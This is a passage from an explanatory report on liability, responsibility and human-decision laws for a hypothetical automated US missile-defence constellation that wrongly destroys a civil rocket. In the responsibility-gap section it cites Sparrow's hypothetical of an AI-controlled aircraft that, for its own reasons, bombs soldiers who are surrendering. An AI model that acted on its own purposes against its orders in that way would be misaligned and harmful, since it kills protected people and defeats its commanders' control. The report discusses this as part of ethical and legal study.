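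The search cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada claimed only about C$6 million, leaving out staff and equipment that it would have paid for anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half of the claim and little more than a fifth of the cost, without expressly acknowledging liability. The settlement took more than three years, even though this was about as simple a case as the Convention could produce. The damage was on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove fault, and Soviet officials had admitted that the debris was theirs.

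Canada also had trouble getting information. In its statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that Moscow had not warned it the satellite was about to come down. On the day of the crash, Canadian officials asked urgent questions about the reactor. The Soviet ambassador offered general reassurance and a team of specialists, but Canada had to repeat its questions several times and received some information only in notes of 21 March and 31 May. Meanwhile, Canadian teams were handling dangerous debris.

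The other precedent involves a deliberate shot. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, relying on two aviation treaties, according to the US Justice Department. The United States raised preliminary objections, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on whether the shooting was lawful. The ICJ's *Settlement Agreement* provides for a payment of $131.8 million to end several disputes. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim. According to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, the State Department said that no American money would go to the Iranian government.

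In the agreement, the United States expressed "deep regret" but did not admit liability. The agreement also rules out using the settlement as a legal precedent, but Country C's lawyers would surely know the figure. At the settlement's rate, compensation for ten deaths would be about $2.5 million, or perhaps $5 million in today's money. At the US agencies' figure of $10 million per life, it would be $100 million. The Convention requires compensation that restores victims to their earlier condition, which gives little guidance on the amount owed for a death.

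### What could the victims recover, and what could they not compel?

Country C has the better claim because it needs to show only that the collision caused the deaths. It could probably expect some money within a few years. Country B might recover the price of its rocket and satellite, perhaps $500 million, if it could prove fault or if Washington wanted to repair relations. Recovering the satellite's lost earnings would be harder because the Convention's definition of damage covers loss of property and does not mention earnings, although Country B could appeal to the same promise of full restoration.

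Neither country could force the United States to pay, because a Claims Commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed beforehand to be bound by it. A claimant has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member commission. The United States could not block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman would then decide alone. Setting up the commission can take about six months, and it then has a year to decide unless it extends the deadline.

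The International Court of Justice might not be able to hear the case, because it needs the consent of both states and neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Liability Convention provides that consent in advance. Iran could point to treaties that protect civil aircraft, but these would probably not cover a rocket.

The Convention does not require a state to hand over evidence. The commission sets its own procedure, so it could ask for the sensor recordings, the software's classification of the rocket and the order that armed the fleet. The United States could refuse because an enemy could learn from these records how to fool or evade the system. That concern would be genuine, but the records would also be the best evidence of fault. If the claimants went to American courts instead, the government could try to withhold the records as state secrets.

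Country B would still have its own tracking data, which could show that the rocket followed its announced path. Country C might have pieces of the interceptor. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States could ask for them back, but it would first have to supply identifying data if Country C requested it. The tracking data and the debris could prove which country fired and that the target was harmless, but they could not show why the software made the mistake.

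The United States might disclose more. It released an unclassified version of its inquiry into the Vincennes shooting within two months of the shooting. A commission also has to publish its award with reasons, so a refusal to cooperate could become public. But the government that fired would decide what to release, and Country B could not check whether engineers had corrected the error before its next launch.

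## Can any person be held responsible?

A government can compensate the families of the ten people killed in Country C without identifying anyone who did wrong. The families would probably also want to know whether any person was to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for, because nobody controlled or foresaw it. If autonomous weapons routinely produce such gaps, that could be a reason not to build the constellation even if it rarely made mistakes.

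### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they have enough control over, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator controls a machine that works as its manual describes and is therefore responsible for what it does, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw.

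Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning while people use them. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody ordered it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the delay was not a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

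Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an armed aircraft whose artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers it recognizes are trying to surrender. It has its own reasons, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an artificial intelligence does it.

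Sparrow first rules out the programmers, unless they were negligent. If they warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

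The commander accepted a risk by ordering the weapon into action, but Sparrow thinks this justifies blaming her only up to a point. If the machine really chooses its own targets, her orders influence what it does but don't determine it, so punishing her for its choice would be unfair. Sparrow argues that holding the machine responsible doesn't make sense either, because people would have to be able to punish it, and they can't punish something that cannot suffer.

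Sparrow's remaining premise is that fighting any war justly requires somebody to be responsible for each death. He considers this the minimum respect owed to the enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents with any weapon sometimes make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, but Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

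In his view, requiring a person to approve each shot would not fully solve the problem. A pilot who fires because a computer has marked something as hostile relies on that classification, much as the Patriot crew did when they fired on the Tornado.

### Does the argument apply to the constellation?

Matthias's responsibility gap depends on a machine that keeps learning in use. An interceptor's software could instead learn from recordings on the ground, and engineers could then freeze it, test it and load the same version onto every satellite. They might still be unable to explain its outputs, which Matthias counts as a loss of control, but they could measure how often it was wrong and refuse to release it. His argument would be much stronger if the satellites changed their own recognition rules in orbit, which designers don't have to allow.

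Sparrow's argument depends on an even more independent machine. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer knows that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the decision to fire. The software that destroyed Country B's rocket had no purposes of its own and badly applied a rule that came from people. On Sparrow's account, the rocket's destruction looks more like the result of a stray shell than like the bombing of surrendering soldiers.

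Robillard (2018) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the more independent machine in Sparrow's argument is incoherent, because it would have to make genuine decisions and yet not be responsible for them.

### Answering for a risk

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but aren't mature enough to be blamed for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were undoubtedly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent.

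Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control and asks what a commander controls. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them

By this test, the officer who armed the fleet did not control the destruction of Country B's rocket, because in most similar situations the software would have recognised the rocket and left it alone. But she did control whether any rocket was at risk, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. He compares this to the case of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

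The officer has a lot of control over the risk of a false engagement, because it depends heavily on how long the fleet stays armed, but has no control over which rocket the fleet will hit. If the fleet mistakenly fires on one harmless launch in 1,000, the same error rate as before, arming it for five days carries about a 0.45 per cent chance of at least one false engagement, and leaving it armed for a year carries about a 28 per cent chance.

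Himmelreich's definition of control is fairly easy to meet. Once the officer has armed the fleet, it either destroys something or it doesn't, so controlling that outcome takes little more than controlling the switch. But he concludes only that the officer is answerable, meaning that she has to explain why she took the risk and perhaps apologise. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what she knew and how careful she was. In another of his examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to justify the decision but may have done nothing wrong.

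He also thinks commanders can foresee mistakes, because armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This holds for the constellation only if the tests produce a meaningful failure rate. If the figure of one in 1,000 came from a poor simulation, the officer could be honestly mistaken about the risk, and the people who gave her the figure would bear more responsibility than she would.

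To divide the blame, Simpson and Müller start from an engineered system's tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its costs and benefits. For a bridge, a regulator enforces the standard, an engineer builds to it and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses in conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met a reasonable standard, any deaths may be nobody's fault. Similarly, a company that sells a valuable drug with a rare and serious side effect may owe its victims compensation without deserving blame.

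Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths of this kind. They consider such a weapon permissible only if it exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, and mention space as one of the places where civilians are rare or easy to identify.

That example looks too optimistic in the rocket case, since wreckage can fall where people live. More importantly, Simpson and Müller justify the risk to civilians by the benefit to those same civilians. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, but the villagers are still safer with it.

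The people of Country C faced no threat like the villagers' flood, because their country had no part in the crisis and the fleet was protecting somebody else. They might benefit if the fleet prevented a nuclear war, but much less directly than the villagers do. They are more like the pedestrians in an example that Simpson and Müller discuss as a possible objection, a world in which only Toads have cars and all the other animals walk. In that world, somebody is to blame every time a car hits a pedestrian. If this comparison is right, the United States could not dismiss the deaths in Country C as the unavoidable failures of a good system.

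Some replies rely on institutions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. That person would then face the consequences and have a strong reason to insist on good tests. But promising to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, just as paying a friend's fine doesn't make someone guilty of the friend's offence.

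### The people who decide beforehand

An artillery officer accepts the risk of a stray shell when she gives the order to fire. With an automatic constellation, people would make the important decisions months or years before the shot, and no single person would make all of them.

| Who | What they decide | What could put them at fault for Country B's rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Programme officials | How sure the software must be before it fires | They accepted more mistakes in order to miss fewer missiles |
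| Engineers | Which rockets the software learns from | They left out rockets like Country B's |
| Testers | Whether the evidence is good enough | They relied on simulations that nobody had checked |
| The official who signs for the system | Whether to put it into service | She ignored a weakness in the test report |
| Political leaders | When and where the fleet may fire by itself | They allowed it to fire on launches from countries outside the crisis |
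| Staff who keep the launch list | Which launches the fleet should expect | They lost Country B's notice |
| The officer who arms the fleet | When automatic fire starts and ends | She left it armed for longer than necessary |
| The operator on duty | Whether to use the veto | He ignored a clear warning |

The decision to accept the software's error rate may matter more than an obvious mistake, such as a clerk losing a launch notice. Suppose that the fleet never fires at a launch on its list, and that the software misclassifies one in 1,000 unlisted launches. If a clerk loses the notice for a launch, the rocket has a one-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed, so the mistake would usually do no harm and might go unnoticed. The official who accepted the error rate imposed the same risk on every unlisted rocket for as long as the software was in use.

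Dividing the decision among so many people also gives each of them an excuse. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may use automation as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. The officer could say that the testers had approved the software, and the testers could say that they had met the requirements. Some of the people involved may have retired by the time of the shot. Private companies add to the number, with 12 working on prototypes of Golden Dome's interceptors alone. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives of four passengers sued the United States and 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its equipment, according to Judge Tashima's opinion in *Nejad v. United States*.

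But making the decisions early can also make blame fairer. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes to decide whether to fire, in the middle of a gunfight. An official who chooses an error rate has months and expert advice, and is not under attack, so she can't use pressure as an excuse for a careless choice.

### Why the operator may take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an accident can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the automated system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

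One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led them to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

Putting a human on the loop, with a veto over the constellation, could provide somebody to blame without adding much control. The operator could easily become a moral crumple zone, because he would have very little time and would depend on the software he was supposed to check. If an interceptor destroyed a civil rocket, an inquiry could quickly establish that he had a veto and didn't use it, which would be much easier to explain to the public than a badly chosen error rate.

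The Patriot tactical director may have been blamed unfairly, if Hawley is right that the Army board judged him with hindsight. But operators are sometimes to blame, as Navy investigators concluded the captain of the Gettysburg was. Whether an operator deserves blame depends on whether they had the time and information to make a better decision.

### Could anyone be convicted?

A war crimes conviction would be very unlikely. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under the statute, a person knows that something will happen if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who accepts a 0.45 per cent chance of a false engagement doesn't have that awareness.

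Leaders who left the fleet armed for ten years would be in a weaker position, because the chance of at least one false engagement would be about 96 per cent. But a prosecutor would still have to show that they intended a criminal attack. War crimes also require an armed conflict, and a single mistaken shot at an uninvolved country's rocket may not count as an armed conflict. The United States also has not joined the Rome Statute.

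Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor might use that reasoning against someone who armed the fleet after it had failed its tests, but it would be little help against someone who relied on honestly reported test results.

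Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished. Software can't commit a crime, so the commander of an automatic fleet would have no crime to prevent or punish. US Army regulations, which Himmelreich quotes, are broader and hold commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". But this is a rule about running an army, and breaking it is not in itself a war crime.

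*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's work on how existing legal doctrines might fill the gap. One such doctrine in ordinary criminal law is innocent agency, under which an adult who sends a small child to steal something is guilty of the theft. It could apply to a commander who deliberately used the fleet to destroy a civil rocket and then blamed the software, but not to one who made an honest mistake.

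US military law is more promising because it punishes neglect of duty even without intent. Convictions can still be hard to get. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only one person, Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised air controllers aboard a radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him.

### Could the families sue?

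Victims don't have to prove intent in a civil lawsuit, but US law protects the government from many such claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for negligence, except over the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied the foreign-country exception to injuries abroad even when the negligence occurred in the United States, so the families in Country C probably couldn't sue the government over negligent testing in California.

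In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected claims over Flight 655 against both the government and companies involved with the Aegis system. The court treated the fighting in the Gulf as a time of war, although Congress had not declared war. The combatant-activities exception therefore barred the claim against the government, even though the crew had hit a civilian aircraft by mistake.

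The exception does not cover contractors directly, but the court still rejected the claims against the companies because allowing them would in effect have created a duty of care towards people the military attacks. The rocket case resembles *Koohi* because in both, an honest mistake led to the destruction of a civil target. But if the fleet fired before any fighting had begun, a company would find it harder to argue that the strike happened in a time of war.

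Contractors also have a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) describes. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. *Boyle* protects a contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned the government of the dangers.

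It is unclear how this would apply to software that had learned to recognise missiles. The Pentagon could specify an error rate, but it could hardly specify the pattern the software uses to tell a missile from a satellite launcher, since even the engineers may not know it. Families could argue that nobody in the government had approved that part of the design. A contractor that had disclosed the error rate would reply that the Pentagon knew the risk and bought the software anyway. Sparrow excuses programmers who admit a weapon's limits for a similar reason.

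In April 2026, the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection in *Hencely*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor detonated a suicide vest at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. An appeals court ruled that federal law blocked his suit because it arose from combatant activities in wartime. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

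The justices said that any protection based on combatant activities could apply only where a contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". A company that loaded an untested update onto the interceptors against instructions could therefore be sued. A company whose software met every requirement could argue that the military decided to let the fleet fire automatically, and *Koohi* might still protect it.

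### Blame, compensation and explanation

The families in Country C have a better chance of compensation than these obstacles suggest, because their government can still claim it under the Liability Convention. The weaknesses of that claim come from the treaty and are the same whether a person or software chose the target.

Somebody will often deserve blame too. In the rocket case, someone lost a notice, and someone else accepted a design in which a lost notice left a civil rocket unprotected. If everyone involved took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but that is also true of some bridge collapses. The bigger danger is that blame falls on the clerk or the operator because their mistakes are easier to see.

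An explanation is the part of accountability most likely to be missing. The officer could say why she armed the fleet, as Himmelreich asks, but not why the software mistook a satellite launcher for a missile. The engineers might not know either.

Secrecy could keep victims' families from learning what happened. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The estate of one sailor sued the makers of the ship's automatic Phalanx gun, which had not stopped the missiles. The government said the case would reveal state secrets, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the estate could not prove its claim without secret information about the weapon. A lawsuit over a constellation could be dismissed for the same reason, even if the military had kept a complete record of every decision.

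## What laws and policies require a human decision?

In December 1987 Congress barred the federal government from paying for a missile defence that could fire on a rising missile without a human decision. The rule is section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1988 and 1989, and it comes closer than any other American law to banning an automatic constellation. Congress does not appear to have repealed it, but it is uncertain whether it still has legal force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires less, and governments meeting in Geneva haven't agreed whether to write binding rules.

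### The 1987 law

Senators had worried about automatic fire since the early days of the Strategic Defense Initiative. At a hearing in April 1984, officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a boost-phase defence might have to respond before anyone could reach the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told President Reagan that he was out of the decision. When David Parnas resigned the following year, he raised the further concern that the software might be wrong. Section 224 required a person to decide, but it set no standard for the software used to advise that person.

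The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* summarises the section as a ban on funding or otherwise supporting command and control systems that would let a strategic defence start firing in the boost or post-boost phase of a missile's flight "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the post-boost phase, after the main engines stop, the missile's upper stage releases its warheads one by one.

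The ban therefore leaves out the midcourse phase and the final descent. It also seems to leave out hypersonic weapons once they are gliding, which Golden Dome's interceptors are also supposed to hit. Congress may have focused on the boost phase because time pressure was greatest there. But even if section 224 is fully in force, the Pentagon could build midcourse interceptors that fire by themselves, even though a midcourse defence usually has time to wait for a person to decide.

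The meaning of "affirmative human decision" matters even more, and the phrase has at least three possible readings:

| Reading | What a person has to do | Can the fleet then choose its own targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Approve each interception | No |
| Middle | Judge that an attack has begun and release the fleet | Yes, during that attack |
| Loose | Switch the fleet to automatic before any launch | Yes, until somebody switches it back |

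The middle reading fits the words best, because Section 224 covers what it takes to "initiate" fire, which suggests one decision to begin rather than a separate decision for every shot. By 1992, Brilliant Pebbles was designed to work roughly this way, with a single human command enabling the whole constellation. Its designers may have added that command because of Section 224, though they could also have had their own reasons. Lowell Wood's original idea of an interceptor with no outside supervision would have been hard to reconcile with the law on any reading.

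The loose reading seems a stretch, though a Pentagon lawyer could defend it on the grounds that somebody deliberately decided to switch the fleet to automatic. That person would have decided to allow firing at some future launch without knowing whether there would be one or what it would be. In the rocket case, the officer who armed the fleet did so days before Country B's launch.

Section 224 also applies to what a system "would permit", so it could matter long before anyone fires. General Guetlein wants to let operators choose any level of automation up to "fully automated". Under the strict reading, and probably the middle one, the government could not pay to develop that setting for boost-phase interceptors, even if no operator ever selected it.

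### Is section 224 still in force?

The U.S. Code's editors summarize section 224 in the past tense, saying it "prohibited" funding. They use the same tense for laws that clearly no longer apply, such as a 1987 requirement for reports in March 1988 and March 1989. This suggests that the editors thought section 224 no longer applied either, but their summary cannot repeal it.

Congress apparently left the 1987 ban in place when it repealed at least three other old missile defence provisions in December 2024. The Code normally records repeals of neighbouring provisions, but it records none for the 1987 section. One of the repealed provisions is easy to confuse with the ban because it was also numbered section 224, but it belonged to a 2002 act and dealt with reports on flight tests.

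The same 1987 act banned certain anti-satellite tests until 1 October 1988. The Code's summary of section 224 gives no end date for the human-decision rule, which makes it less likely that Congress meant the rule to expire after a year or two.

The Pentagon could reasonably argue that the rule ended when the funding or the programme did, since the section appeared in an act that authorised two years of spending, under a heading about the Strategic Defense Initiative, which ended in 1993. But the summary refers to strategic defence "against ballistic missile threats" in general, which describes Golden Dome quite well, and American statutes don't usually lapse through disuse.

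In 2017 Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop a space-based layer capable of boost-phase defence, if money was available, and to plan for a possible live interception in fiscal 2022. The law set out the phases of development in detail, including a test bed for fire control, but neither required nor excluded a human decision. The agency could have obeyed both this law and the older one requiring a human decision by building interceptors that fired only on a person's order, so the 2017 law is weak evidence that Congress had abandoned the requirement.

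Section 224 is probably still law, but no court appears to have ruled on it. It would also be hard to enforce. Few people could sue, because they would have to show that the spending had injured them personally. Congress could withhold money, and GAO could advise it on whether the Pentagon had spent funds unlawfully, but both would first need to know what the software allowed the interceptors to do. Congress could settle the matter much more easily by repealing the section or by re-enacting it with a definition of the decision it requires.

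### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's general policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

The 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A constellation would therefore be autonomous under the directive whether a human is on the loop or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

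Pre-delegation could blur this distinction. Suppose a commander authorises the fleet in advance to destroy any long-range missile that rises from a particular country. Because no missile has launched when she gives the order, software would later determine whether each rising rocket belonged to that group. It would therefore be more natural to call the fleet an autonomous weapon operating under her limits than a semi-autonomous one. The Pentagon might still argue that she has selected a "specific target group", which would make the fleet semi-autonomous and spare it a special review.

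The directive's central requirement is that designs allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 the United States told other governments in Geneva that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level of judgement depended on the weapon and the situation.

For a boost-phase interceptor, this flexibility could make the standard circular. Officials could decide that the fleet must fire within seconds, then conclude that no human judgement during the engagement is appropriate because there is no time for it. Under section 224, by contrast, a designer whose system left too little time for a human decision would have to make more time, perhaps by buying more interceptors, or abandon the weapon.

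The directive also requires realistic testing and designs that reduce the chance of engaging the wrong target. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt an operator for further input. These rules would matter a great deal for a fleet that officers arm for five days over one region.

The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting new targets by itself if it loses communications. An interceptor that normally needs a person's approval would therefore have to hold fire if an enemy jammed it. The directive has no equally firm rule for weapons designed to be autonomous, so whether such a weapon held fire or kept acting on its last permission would depend largely on the officials who reviewed it.

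Those reviews take place twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews, but not the separate legal review, for an urgent military need. It is debatable whether prize agreements for prototypes count as formal development. If they don't, companies could settle much of an interceptor's design before the first review.

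American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, so this commitment doesn't cover the decision to fire them. But the sensors that guide the constellation might also warn the president of an attack. A person might then have to check an alarm before it influenced a nuclear decision, even though the same alarm could launch an interceptor without a human check.

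### Does the defensive exemption cover satellites?

The directive excuses some automatic defences from senior review. They must be under an operator's supervision and must attack equipment rather than people. They may be used only for local defence against attacks that are too fast or too large to handle otherwise, and only to protect manned installations or platforms. The exemption suits weapons such as the Phalanx gun on a warship, but an orbital interceptor meets only some of its conditions:

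| Condition | Phalanx on a warship | Interceptor protecting the United States |
|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises it | Yes | Only while the links work |
| It attacks equipment | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the target correctly |
| The attack is very fast or very large | Yes | Yes |
| The defence is local | Yes | No |
| It protects a manned installation or platform | Yes | Only in a very loose sense |

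An interceptor over Siberia that protects the whole United States is not providing local defence in any ordinary sense, even though the country contains many manned installations. The restriction to local defence is also sensible, because a ship's crew can clear the area around the ship and find out which friendly aircraft are nearby, whereas a constellation's operators would be firing into airspace, or the space above it, that other countries use for their own launches.

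The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations. If "vehicles" includes satellites, the Pentagon might be able to let interceptors protect themselves and each other without senior review, as long as an operator supervised them. That would be troubling, because an interceptor defending itself might fire at another country's inspection satellite.

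An automatic constellation should therefore need senior approval for its main job. This is an obstacle, but a small one, because the president ordered the programme and the officials who would grant the approval all work under him or the Secretary of Defense. The directive controls who may permit automatic fire much more than it limits automatic fire itself.

### What Congress has asked of Golden Dome

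Recent legislation has given Congress more information about Golden Dome but has not restored the explicit rule of 1987. The most relevant proposal is the U.S. Senate's *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2142, which Senators Dan Sullivan and Kevin Cramer introduced in June 2025. It would have required a missile defence strategy within a year, including "a clear human chain of command" for the systems and their responses.

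This wording would help with Gopalaswamy and Dant's complaint that nobody has decided who adjusts the level of automation, because the Pentagon would at least have to name the people in charge. But a chain of command can exist with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it, so a general could clearly be in command of a fleet that fired without her approval.

Another part of the bill would have exempted Golden Dome from Directive 5000.01, which covers how the Pentagon buys weapons, and from the manual on setting military requirements, but not from the directive on autonomy. However, the bill would also have barred officers other than the Secretary of Defense from exercising authority over the programme's manager, unless the president, the Secretary or a statute directed otherwise. The manager might have used that clause to resist the senior review of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could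 have answered that the autonomy directive was itself an instruction issued under the Secretary's authority.

The Senate sent S. 2142 to its Armed Services Committee. The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, adopted a policy of maintaining "a next-generation missile defense shield", a phrase that also appears in S. 2142. Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch*, published shortly before Congress passed the act, summarises the compromise text without mentioning a human chain of command. However, a short article about a bill of more than 3,000 pages is poor evidence that the text has no such wording.

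According to Payload, the act requires quarterly briefings on Golden Dome and an annual report, which must cover:

- air and missile threats to the United States
- changes in cost and schedule
- the tests planned for the following year
- any new legal authority needed to operate the system

The last item would give the Pentagon an occasion to tell Congress if it believed that section 224 prevented automatic fire. But the Pentagon would have no reason to raise the subject if it had privately decided that the section no longer applied, or that switching on automatic mode counted as an affirmative human decision. The reports and briefings also end when Golden Dome reaches full operational capability, which is when Congress could learn the most from how people were using it.

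The fiscal 2025 defence act separately requires reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed, but only until the end of 2029. Purchases of the interceptors could not start before 2030, so the requirement may expire before a constellation exists.

Congress wrote section 1653, the ban on privatised interception, to keep companies from deciding when to fire, so a court might hesitate to read it as a rule against software. Still, the section appears to require an official to choose the target, and it is hard to see how an official could choose a target without knowing about it.

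The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would require a plan for buying Golden Dome's munitions, covering the quantities needed by 2028, factories' capacity to make each munition, and whether alternatives would work. The text's missile defence provision has no rule on who decides to fire, although lawmakers could add one before the final act.

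### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to require a human decision through its contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use of the model, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

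Defence officials told reporters that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM if one were flying towards the United States. According to the officials, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

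The example doesn't show that missile defence needs a fully autonomous weapon, even though nobody would want to telephone a supplier during a nuclear attack. Claude could help to analyse tracks or compare plans while a person decided whether to fire. A large language model would also be a strange choice for controlling a boost-phase interceptor, which needs small, fast programs that engineers can test thoroughly.

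The dispute shows why the meaning of "lawful" matters. If section 224 is still in force, permission for any lawful use would exclude a boost-phase defence that opened fire without a human decision. Otherwise, it could include one, as long as senior officials had approved it under the Pentagon's directive.

### The Geneva talks

International negotiations have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One of its five protocols bans blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

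In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work by adopting a report with elements for a possible agreement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomes the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. The organisation also says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by having references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed.

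Those deletions would matter more for a constellation than for many other weapons, because rules that begin when a commander uses the weapon would not cover the choices people make during design. The families in Country C would need traceability, the ability to follow a decision back through the system, to learn why the software chose that rocket.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

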